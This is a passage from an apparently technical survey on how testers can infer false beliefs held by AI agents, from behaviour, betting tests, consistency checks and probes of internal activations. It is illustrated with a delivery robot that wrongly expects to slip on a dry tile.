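| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentences almost as well as the videos, but they did little better than guessing when they relied on the sentences. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the sentences, and only about 28% of those confident answers were right. The illusion of explanatory depth may explain this, since a simple sentence is easy to understand even if it reveals little about the agent.

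With the sentences, people also chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" only 86 times, although the two answers were correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to do something sensible.

Other kinds of explanation have also had limited benefits. In *ACTER* (2024), some participants saw examples of how different earlier actions would have prevented a crash. They later identified which action to change in 42.6% of new crashes, compared with 42.2% for participants whose explanations didn't suggest a change.

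It may also help to let people choose which parts of an agent's real behaviour they watch. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a small comparison between HIGHLIGHTS, which selects important moments from an agent's behaviour, and an interactive system called ASQ-IT. Three of the five people who used HIGHLIGHTS rejected the correct hypothesis in favour of a more general one that was only partly right. Six of the eight who used ASQ-IT adjusted their confidence to fit what they found, but one became more confident in a partial answer because of confirmation bias.

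The groups are too small for a reliable comparison. Still, an overseer who suspects that the delivery robot is avoiding slippery floors should be able to ask for recordings of it on other smooth tiles and on carpet, since some of them could prove the suspicion wrong. A developer should also measure how accurately overseers identify seeded faults instead of asking them how well they understand the agent.

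### Language models as readers of behaviour

A developer could also give recordings of an agent to a language model. *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models, the newest being GPT-4o, on about 2,000 steps from seven control tasks. The models received a description of the task and a short history of states, actions and rewards, then predicted either the agent's next action or whether each number describing the state would go up, go down or stay the same.

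In the simplest task, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The language models predicted the agent's action correctly over 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did worse on harder tasks, such as controlling a robot arm. They also had more trouble predicting changes in the car's speed than in its position. Explaining the physics of the task to the models improved their predictions of both actions and effects, but very long histories sometimes made the predictions worse. Current models are much more capable and may do considerably better.

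Lu and colleagues also noticed that the language models sometimes seemed to predict what a good agent would do instead of what this agent had been doing, a bias that could matter for finding false beliefs. For example, the agent always accelerated towards the goal near the top of the hill, but the language models suggested braking to avoid overshooting, no matter how much of the agent's history they had seen.

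A language model with this bias might explain the delivery robot's detour by assuming the tile is wet. Telling the model that the tile is dry and that the robot may be mistaken could help, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this. A developer could also have the model write query rules for a program to check. Lam and colleagues noticed that students often wrote many variations of the same rule, and suggest generating these automatically.

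## Can false beliefs be inferred from what an agent does?

One detour around the dry tile shows only that the delivery robot puts the slip probability above 0.4. A tester can learn more by changing the length of the detour and watching what the robot does. The tester doesn't need a search tree, an explanation or access to the robot's network.

### Changing the length of the detour

If the detour takes D steps, the robot should cross the tile only when it expects crossing to take fewer:

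4 + 10p < D, which means p < (D − 4) / 10

Here p is the robot's believed slip probability, which can differ from the true one. Suppose the robot takes an 11-step detour but crosses the tile when the detour takes 13 steps. Taking the detour implies that p is above 0.7, and crossing the tile implies that it is below 0.9. The true value is 0.2, so the tester knows that the robot's belief is false and roughly how large the error is.

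The robot has to know how long each detour is, or the tester will mistake an error about the detour for an error about the tile. If the robot is still learning, the tester should start with short detours and lengthen them gradually, because the robot's first crossing could change its belief.

Many agents choose partly at random. A common model of this says that they usually take the better option, but make more mistakes when two options are close:

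P(cross) = 1 / (1 + e^(C − D))

C is the number of steps the robot expects crossing to take. Suppose the detour takes 11 steps. If the robot believes p is 0.8, C is 12 and it will cross 27% of the time. If it believes p is 0.2, C is 6 and it will cross 99.3% of the time. A single detour is therefore about 110 times as likely under the false belief (0.8) as under the true one (0.2).

Randomness can even help the tester. If the robot always took the better route, its choice would only show whether C was above or below 11. But if it crosses 27% of the time, a tester who knows how random its choices are can infer that C is about 12.

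### Finding beliefs that make odd actions sensible

Most tasks have too many states for a tester to work out thresholds by hand. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) develops a general method for inferring beliefs about dynamics from recorded actions. Its aim was to help people control machines, but the same calculation applies to an artificial agent.

A better-known technique, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. It usually assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics and makes mistakes at random. Reddy and colleagues instead start from a known goal and search for dynamics under which the observed actions would have been nearly optimal.

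A standard model of learning doesn't work here. It would look at what happened after each action and recover the true dynamics, whereas the tester wants to know what the agent expected to happen. The only evidence of that is the agent's choice of action, which the method models with three equations:

P(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, b), summed over all actions b

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′

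V(s) = log Σ e^Q(s, b), summed over all actions b

T is the transition function the agent believes is correct, and R is the known reward. Q(s, a) is the value the agent places on taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value it places on being in state s. As before, γ sets how much later rewards count. The first equation extends the robot's choice between two routes to any number of actions.

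The method adjusts T and Q together to make this total as small as possible:

−Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded actions and is small when the model makes them likely. In the second sum, δ(s, a) is the difference between the two sides of the equation for Q. That equation keeps the values consistent with the believed dynamics, and ρ sets how strictly the method enforces it.

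Several sets of beliefs often explain the recordings equally well. If an agent has only ever had to reach one door, the method could infer that the agent believes every action leads straight to that door, because nothing the agent did would then look like a mistake.

Reddy and colleagues reduce this problem by recording the agent on several tasks, each with its own values but all fitting the same believed dynamics. They also tried assuming that any outcome the agent expects from an action is one that some available action could really cause. This helped when the agent's beliefs were close to the truth, but it would rule out a belief in an impossible event, such as a fireball vanishing in mid-air.

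The method accurately recovered simulated users' badly mistaken beliefs about how their actions moved them around, and it did better with more tasks.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game about using thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The method modeled their play as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A computer assistant used this slower model to infer where each player was trying to go, then chose the thruster that would take them there in the real game. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

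This is good evidence that the inferred dynamics were useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed them, because nobody knows what the players actually believed. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players regardless of their beliefs. Reddy and colleagues point out that people could know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

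### Inferring beliefs and goals together

*Inverse rational control* infers both what an agent believes and what it wants. It assumes that the agent chooses the best action according to its own model, which may be wrong. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) call such an agent "rational but not optimal" in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*.

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tested an early version on a simulated animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box is an unreliable sign of whether it contains food. The animal can wait, walk to a box or press a button to open it. Walking and pressing the button both reduce its reward.

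The researchers gave the animal false beliefs about dynamics, or how often things change. For example, food appeared in an empty first box with a probability of 0.15 per time step, but the animal assumed 0.20. The animal also had a belief about the current state, which was the probability that each box contained food, and it updated this belief as it saw new colours.

The method had to infer all of this from 5,000 time steps of actions and observations. It repeated two steps:

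1. Given a guess about the animal's assumptions and costs, work out what it probably believed about the boxes at each moment.
2. Adjust the guess to make the animal's actions more likely, given those moment-to-moment beliefs.

The estimates were close to the true values. Wu and colleagues then built a second animal with the estimated values, and it behaved much like the original. For instance, it pressed the button about as often and spent about as long in each place. However, the two animals had slightly different beliefs and costs, so similar behaviour doesn't show that the inferred beliefs are exactly right.

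Kwon and colleagues extended the approach to smooth movement. In their task, a firefly blinks briefly on a plain with no landmarks, and the agent has to travel to where it was. The agent can judge its speed from the texture of the ground moving past.

Solving the task afresh for every possible set of beliefs would take too long. The researchers therefore trained one neural network to act well for a whole range of beliefs and goals, which it received as an extra input, θ. They then looked for the θ that best explained another agent's recorded movements. The tester can't see what that agent perceived, so the method generates 50 possible histories of its observations and averages this score over them:

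Σ [log P(observation | state, θ) + log P(action | belief, θ)]

The sum is over time steps, and "belief" means the agent's estimate of the current state. Recordings of 500 fireflies were enough to recover the simulated agent's beliefs and goals accurately.

In both studies, the agent acted rationally on a model of the kind the researchers were searching for, which a trained network may not do. The search can also find only errors that the tester has allowed for. Wu and colleagues suggest using the method to detect a superstition that food in one box is related to food in the other, but the tester would first have to include such a relationship among the possibilities.

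### ToMnet

Another approach is to train a network to predict other agents without specifying how beliefs and goals produce actions. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind, describes an influential example called ToMnet.

ToMnet learned to predict what agents in small grid worlds would do next from their past movements. One experiment resembled a classic test of whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. An agent with a limited field of view saw its target object but had to go somewhere else first. Sometimes the objects in the grid changed places while it was away. If this happened out of its sight, the agent tended to head for the target's old location, and ToMnet learned to predict this.

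The agent was wrong about the environment's current state, not its dynamics. ToMnet also gives a tester only a prediction of what the agent would do, not a statement of what it believed.

### When a different goal explains the same choices

A tester who sees the delivery robot take an 11-step detour and refuse a 13-step one can explain this without a false belief about slipping. All of these robots would expect the same total cost from crossing the tile:

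| Believed slip probability | Cost of a slip, in steps | Extra dislike of smooth floors, in steps | Total cost of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 12 |

The robots in the last two rows have the correct slip probability. The tester can't tell any of the four robots apart by having them choose between this tile and a detour, however many times the test is repeated. This is an *identifiability* problem, meaning that several answers fit the data and more data of the same kind won't help.

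The same thing can happen in more complicated tasks. In the foraging task, an animal that expects more food should open the boxes more often, but Wu and colleagues found that a higher penalty for pressing the button could offset this. Reddy and colleagues tried a method that inferred the reward and the dynamics together. It did better than chance but much worse than their own method, which learned the dynamics from tasks with known rewards. They relate this result to Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's mathematical analysis of how hard it is to infer someone's preferences and rationality together.

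Fitting a belief to an agent's behavior doesn't show that the agent has any beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that a tester can assign a world model and a set of preferences to an agent that chooses completely at random.

The tester can tell the explanations apart by finding a situation in which the robot would act differently under each one. Suppose the robot has correctly learned that it slips on wet tiles 80% of the time. If a slip is as bad for the robot as 10 extra steps, it should accept a detour of up to 12 steps around a wet tile. If a slip is as bad as 40 extra steps, the limit is 36. If the robot dislikes smooth floors, the limit is 18. But the tester needs to know what the robot believes about wet tiles, and that belief could be false too.

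### Having the agent bet on what will happen

Some agents accept instructions, so the tester can set their goal instead of guessing it. Richens and colleagues use this idea to prove that a sufficiently capable agent's policy determines an approximate world model. They find the world model from the policy and a goal, whereas planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a world model.

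Their proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose a tester tells the delivery robot to press button A or button B and then cross the tile 20 times. If it presses A, it succeeds if it slips at most k times. If it presses B, it succeeds if it slips more than k times. The robot should press whichever button it thinks is more likely to lead to success:

| k | Chance of at most k slips if p = 0.2 | Button | Chance of at most k slips if p = 0.8 | Button |
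|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | B | under 0.1% | B |
| 4 | 63% | A | under 0.1% | B |
| 15 | over 99.9% | A | 37% | B |
| 16 | over 99.9% | A | 59% | A |

The tester raises k until the robot switches from B to A. If the switch comes at k\*, the estimated probability for n crossings is

(k\* − ½) / n

A robot with the correct belief switches at 4, which gives an estimate of 0.175. A robot that believes the probability is 0.8 switches at 16, which gives 0.775.

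The tester only needs to see which button the robot presses. The robot never has to cross the tile, so the test is quick and gives the robot no evidence that could change its belief. The robot's preferences also matter less, because the tester has defined success. A dislike of smooth floors shouldn't affect the choice if both buttons lead to 20 crossings.

### How accurate the bets are

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

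It must also be good at pursuing goals made up of several steps. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. If the agent's chance of achieving every goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in the estimated probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A bet on 100 crossings has a depth of 201, with one step for the button and two for each crossing (reaching the tile and getting a particular result). If δ is 0.1 and the true probability P of that result is 0.2, the error is at most about 0.04. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

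The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the largest possible error in the same test is also about 0.01, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. This matters for safety because an agent might be good at long tasks without having learned about a rare accident.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement and extracted each agent's beliefs from its choices alone. The table shows the average difference between the extracted probabilities and the true ones:

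| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The extracted models were still fairly accurate for agents with enough experience, which suggests the method doesn't depend on near-perfect performance.

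Each row levels off as the goals get longer, probably because the agents' own models were wrong. Longer bets measure an agent's belief more precisely, but they don't make a false belief more accurate. The agents in this experiment had explicit models, so the researchers could have compared the extracted probabilities with what each agent believed. They report only the comparison with the true environment, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method finds false beliefs.

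### Agents that are consistently wrong

The delivery robot does not meet the theorem's competence requirement. If k is 10, it presses B, which has a 0.06% chance of success, although A has a 99.94% chance. We therefore can't use the theorem to judge how close the robot's extracted belief is to the truth.

Richens and colleagues show that the method still works when the agent's choices would be good if its model of the environment were true. The method then recovers the agent's model instead of the true dynamics, with the same limit on the error. For the delivery robot, it would return a slip probability close to 0.8.

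A tester could then compare this number with the true one or, if nobody knows the true one, use it in a common-sense check.

The tester should first check that the robot's choices are consistent, because fitting a single number to them would hide any inconsistency. As k rises, the robot should switch from B to A once and not switch back. Bets on slipping and on not slipping should give probabilities that add up to about 1, and bets on 20 and 100 crossings should give similar answers. If the choices fail these checks, the robot may be bad at working out the odds or have no stable belief about the tile.

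Testing every belief would take a long time. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, each action could lead to up to 5 states, so there were up to 500 probabilities to find. A tester could find each one with about 7 bets of 100 crossings by halving the range of k each time, which makes up to 3,500 bets. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many states for this. A tester would have to pick a few beliefs that matter, and the robot would have to understand the bets, which a robot trained only to deliver parcels wouldn't.

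### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The tester now looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to press A than B. The agent's failure rate δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between A and B would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and the tester could infer nothing about its beliefs from its choices.

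For n crossings, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With 100 crossings, a true probability of 0.2 and a δ of 0.1, this is about 0.07, compared with 0.04 for an agent that doesn't choose at random.

The extended theorem also covers agents that can't see the full state, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. There is no time limit, so an agent can reach the right place by wandering at random, and it only has to get the first choice right. If the goals referred to what the agent can see, it might not need to know the underlying dynamics at all. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

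Cifuentes also simplified the bets. "At most 4 slips in 20 crossings" covers 6,196 different sequences of slips and safe crossings. It is enough to offer two sequences, such as slipping r times in a row or crossing safely s times in a row. The robot should choose the slips if

p^r > (1 − p)^s

A robot that believes p is 0.8 would bet on 7 slips in a row (21% likely) over one safe crossing (20%), but would bet on one safe crossing over 8 slips in a row (17%). If it chooses reliably, these two choices show that its belief is between about 0.797 and 0.812. A robot with the correct belief would reject the bet on 7 slips, since it would expect to win about once in 78,000 tries.

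### Agents without a consistent map

These methods look for one model that explains all of an agent's choices, but some agents don't seem to have one. For example, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on Manhattan taxi directions. Nearly all of the networks' turns were legal, but the map reconstructed from their routes contained impossible streets.

Checking one move at a time can miss this kind of problem. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. A tester checking its moves could not detect the problem until a column was full.

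They therefore tested longer sequences of moves in two ways. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should allow the same directions from there. If two routes lead to different situations, there should be some directions that it allows after one but not the other. They trained networks on the shortest routes between places, on shortest routes with some variation to imitate traffic, and on random wandering:

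| Training routes | Treated the same situation alike | Found the directions that separate different situations |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with variation | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 50% | 100% |

The network trained on random routes also coped much better with detours. When the researchers replaced half of its turns with random legal ones, 97% of its routes were still valid, compared with none for the network trained on the shortest routes. Random routes probably helped because they cover streets and turns that an efficient driver would avoid.

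Even this network's map had impossible streets. To test whether random errors could explain them, the researchers took correct routes, added random errors at the network's own error rate, and reconstructed a map from the result. This map was much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes therefore seem to come from a faulty picture of the city, rather than from occasional errors in using an accurate one.

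A tester could use the first test on the delivery robot without knowing the true slip probability. The robot should treat the tile the same way whether it arrives from the left or the right. If it crosses when it arrives from one side but takes the detour when it arrives from the other, with everything else equal, at least one choice must be wrong. As with the mirrored predictions in Tug of War, the test doesn't show which one.

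### What a network learns from a few new examples

Testers can also infer what a network has learned about its environment from how it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an *inductive bias probe*, which examines the network's behaviour rather than its activations. The tester trains the network on a small set of new examples whose answers depend only on the state of the environment, checks its answers to other inputs, and repeats this with many sets of examples. A network that uses the right states should usually give the same answer for two inputs that represent the same state, and often give different answers for inputs that represent different states.

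They tried this with a network trained to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. According to Newton's law of gravity, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to another model, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

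That comparison may be somewhat unfair. A light planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a network given only positions may have had little chance of inferring that mass. But this wouldn't explain why the network also got the effect of distance wrong, or why the formula changed from sample to sample.

The experiment shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee an understanding that carries over to a related task. It doesn't show that the network held five false beliefs about gravity while it was predicting orbits. The network didn't need the concept of force for that task, just as Johannes Kepler described the shapes of orbits decades before Newton explained them. It may have had no belief about force until the researchers trained it to give answers.

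The researchers found a clue in the board game Othello about what such networks learn instead. They took networks trained to predict moves and trained them further to describe the whole board. The networks often described the board incorrectly, but their boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to track what they needed to predict the next move and to confuse positions that differed only in other ways. In further tests, networks that were better at telling such positions apart were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as saying which player had more pieces.

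A similar test could help explain the delivery robot's detour. A tester could teach the robot a new rule from a few examples, such as slowing down on wet tiles but not on carpet, then see what it does on a dry, smooth tile. If it slows down there too, it may be treating dry and wet tiles as the same kind of floor. This would suggest where the number 0.8 came from, though it wouldn't reveal the number itself. The tester should use a copy of the robot, because teaching it the new rule could change the belief they are trying to find.

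## Can false beliefs be read from an agent's internal activations?

A developer who has a copy of the delivery robot can also inspect the numbers its network computes. Starting with the camera image, each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer determines whether the robot crosses the tile or takes the detour. The lists in between are the network's *activations*. If the robot expects to slip, some of these numbers should differ from what they would be if it expected to cross safely.

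Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare reading beliefs from a network's activations to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. The network is easier to study in some ways, because a developer can record every number in it exactly, change any of them, and restart it from the same state as often as necessary, but there are no labels showing what the numbers represent.

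### Training a probe

To train a probe for slipperiness, a tester shows the robot several thousand tiles and records the activations h from one layer for each. The tester labels each tile with the truth, y, which is 1 if the tile is slippery and 0 if it isn't. A *linear probe* then multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

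Here w · h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make this total over all the tiles as small as possible:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Each term is small when the probe gives the right answer a high probability. The tester scores the finished probe on tiles that weren't in the training data.

Real layers contain thousands of numbers, but suppose h has only two, 1.2 and 0.4. If the weights are 2 and −1 and b is −0.5, the total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probe's estimated probability that the tile is slippery is 82%.

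A linear probe can miss information that the activations hold in another form. Suppose a board-game network records whether each piece belongs to the player about to move, and also whose turn it is. A piece is black if it is black's turn and the piece belongs to the player about to move, or if it is white's turn and the piece belongs to the opponent. No weighted sum of those two facts can determine whether the piece is black. A *non-linear probe* can combine them because it is a small neural network with its own layer between the activations and the answer.

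A high score from a more powerful probe is harder to interpret. A large enough probe could learn to recognise slippery tiles from whatever information about the camera image remains in the layer. Its score would then measure how well the probe recognises slippery tiles rather than how well the robot does.

### Baselines

A tester can estimate how much the probe contributes by training an identical one on shuffled labels. In one version, the tester randomly labels each kind of tile "slippery" or "not slippery", so marble and blue tiles might share a label. The robot has no reason to store these categories. If the probe scores 85% on them and 90% on the real ones, most of its score comes from its ability to learn arbitrary answers. A score of 50% on the random categories would make the 90% much more convincing.

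A second version shuffles the labels of individual images. The labels then have no relation to the images, so the probe should score no better than chance on new images. If it does better, some of the test images have probably leaked into the training data along with their shuffled labels.

An untrained network provides another baseline. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible findings about networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. An untrained network still passes on much of its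 input, so a probe might read a tile's shininess from its activations.

### Is the error the agent's or the probe's?

Even a probe that beats these baselines may not show what the agent believes, because it was trained on labels from the real environment. It shows where the true state of the environment can be decoded from the activations, but the agent may base its actions on something else.

Suppose the robot's network encodes that a tile is smooth and dry, then wrongly predicts from the smoothness that the robot will slip. A probe trained on whether tiles are actually slippery will learn to use the dryness, because that gives the right answer. It will output "not slippery" while the robot detours around the tile. A probe can learn to correct for a false belief more easily when the belief is more consistent.

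A tester could avoid this by training the probe only on tiles where the robot's choices show that its belief is correct, then applying it to the dry, smooth tile. The training tiles would need some variety, because if every slippery one were wet, the probe might learn to detect water.

A probe can also report false beliefs that the agent doesn't have. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 dry tiles and wrongly believes that 20 of them are slippery, and the probe misreads the robot's belief 10% of the time. The probe will report 18 of the 20 false beliefs, along with 98 that don't exist, so only 16% of its reports are correct.

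The robot's actions can help separate its false beliefs from the probe's errors. Suppose the robot takes a detour around 90% of the tiles it believes are slippery and, for unrelated reasons, around 5% of the others. It will avoid about 18% of the tiles that the probe reads as slippery, compared with 5% of the rest. If all the decoding errors were the probe's own, the two rates would be the same. Among the tiles that the probe reads as slippery and the robot avoids, the robot holds a false belief about roughly 77%.

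This comparison can mislead if something else causes both kinds of error. In dim light, the probe might misread more tiles and the robot might drive badly for other reasons. The tester should compare tiles seen under similar conditions and check whether the robot's specific mistake would make sense if it held the decoded belief. Taking a detour makes sense if the robot believes the tile is slippery, but bumping into a wall doesn't.

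### Editing the decoded belief

A stronger test changes the belief and leaves everything else alone. To make a linear probe's total equal a chosen value t, the tester can replace the activations with

h′ = h + [(t − (w · h + b)) / (w · w)] w

This is the smallest change that has the desired effect. In the example with two activations, setting t to −1.5 changes them from 1.2 and 0.4 to 0 and 1.0, and the probe's reading falls from 82% to 18%. If the robot then crosses the tile, its choice probably depended on the decoded information.

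The robot might also change its route because the edit disrupted the network. The tester should therefore try random edits of the same size, and check that the robot still behaves normally where slipperiness doesn't matter. If the robot still takes the detour after the edit, the result is less informative, because the probe may have found a copy of the information that the network never uses, or the network may store the belief in several places.

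### What game-playing networks represent

Board games are convenient for testing probes because the true position is always known. Earlier research found that a network trained only to predict moves in Othello represents the board, and that this representation affects the moves it predicts. Later work decoded the board with linear probes.

But errors in a decoded board can be impossible to confirm from behaviour. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks often confused positions that had the same legal moves. If a decoded board has one disc the wrong colour but the legal moves are unchanged, the network's next move can't show whether the network or the probe made the mistake.

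In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared four agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions, with and without access to the agent's internal computations. For MuZero, which plans explicitly, access to its preferred rollout (a simulated sequence of future moves) raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. Two agents without an explicit plan became only moderately more predictable when the predictor was given their activations.

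The researchers also painted a random empty tile blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves. For the two agents without explicit plans, using activations didn't improve the predictions. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignored the blue tile because it had no effect on reward. A probe may therefore fail because the agent has no belief about what is being probed.

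A further test used deliberately inaccurate world models. Predictions of agents' actions based on their plans were still more robust than predictions based on simulating the agents in those models. This is probably because an agent follows its plan even if the plan comes from a wrong world model, which makes plans a good place to look for false beliefs.

### A language model's map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's mistakes made sense given what a probe decoded from its activations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, which had to reach a goal in grids of 7×7 to 15×15 cells with varying numbers of walls. At each step, it received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose a direction.

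The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning, and again after it had finished. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produced a complete map.

On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe identified 75.7% of cells correctly from the activations before reasoning, compared with 39.1% for a linear one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores the map non-linearly, but a linear probe adds the contributions of the activations and the coordinates separately, so it can barely represent "the goal is in row 3, column 7". A separate linear probe for each cell would have been a fairer test.

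The paper doesn't report a shuffled-label or untrained-network baseline for the map. A baseline would help because some cells are easy to guess. For example, in an 11×11 grid, a probe could label the 40 edge cells as walls using only the grid's size and each cell's coordinates.

The decoded maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also marked several nearby cells and often missed walls. The most likely cell for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

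Some of the blur probably came from the probe. The researchers trained it on equal numbers of each kind of cell by repeating the rare kinds. Suppose the activations indicate a 5% chance that a cell contains the agent and a 95% chance that it is open. If the repetition raises the ratio of agent cells to open cells 100-fold, the probe's estimate for the agent will be 84%.

The maps' accuracy also fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned. But a probe for the model's plan predicted the next action correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, although sequences of five or more actions were easier to decode before reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from describing the grid to choosing a move. An error in a map decoded after reasoning could therefore mean only that the model no longer needed that information in its activations.

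### Did the agent's actions fit the decoded map?

To find out, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on both the real grid and the map decoded before reasoning, then compared them with what the agent did:

| Grid size | Moves that were right on the real grid | Moves that were right on the decoded map | Share of real mistakes that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
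| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the agent's mistakes would have been correct moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many of its failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid.

However, the agent's actions overall fit the decoded map no better than the real grid. Out of every 1,000 moves on the largest grids, roughly 130 were right only on the decoded map and roughly 130 only on the real one. On the smallest grids, about 13 were right only on the decoded map and 86 only on the real one. Many of the errors in the decoded map must therefore have been the probe's mistakes or errors that the agent didn't act on.

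It's also unclear how many of the 58% were coincidences. When the goal is diagonally across an open grid, two of the four possible moves are correct, so a wrong map can easily make a mistaken move look right. Adding random errors of the same size to the real grid and counting how many mistakes they explain would help estimate this. Vafa and colleagues made a similar comparison for their taxi networks' street maps, but Arghal and colleagues don't report one.

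One analysis allowed for blur in the decoded maps by using the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then fitted the agent's moves better than the real grid did. But using more positions gives a move more chances to count as correct, and the real grid had no such allowance.

The researchers also replaced activations with ones from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even in the places the probe had read. Replacing them in every layer at once did change the move, but doing that for the whole grid is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid. These experiments therefore don't show that the model used the map the probe decoded. It could use the grid in its prompt instead.

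The map shows where things are, so even a correct reading wouldn't reveal a false belief about dynamics. The agent may have held such a belief in another of the study's experiments, where the researchers added a key but no door. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. It may have expected the key to be useful, or it may have learned to pursue keys for their own sake because they usually matter in games. To distinguish these explanations, a probe would have to decode what the agent expected to happen after it picked up the key.

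### When does a representation count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a representation in a language model is enough like a belief to deserve the name. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the decoded answers are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the truth.
- *Coherence*: the answers are consistent with one another and don't depend on wording.
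- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation when it chooses its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein's reasoning for requiring accuracy resembles how people interpret an unknown language. Interpreters start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and only then can they recognise a mistake. Similarly, a tester looking for false beliefs needs a probe that works on ordinary tiles before trusting its reading of an unusual one.

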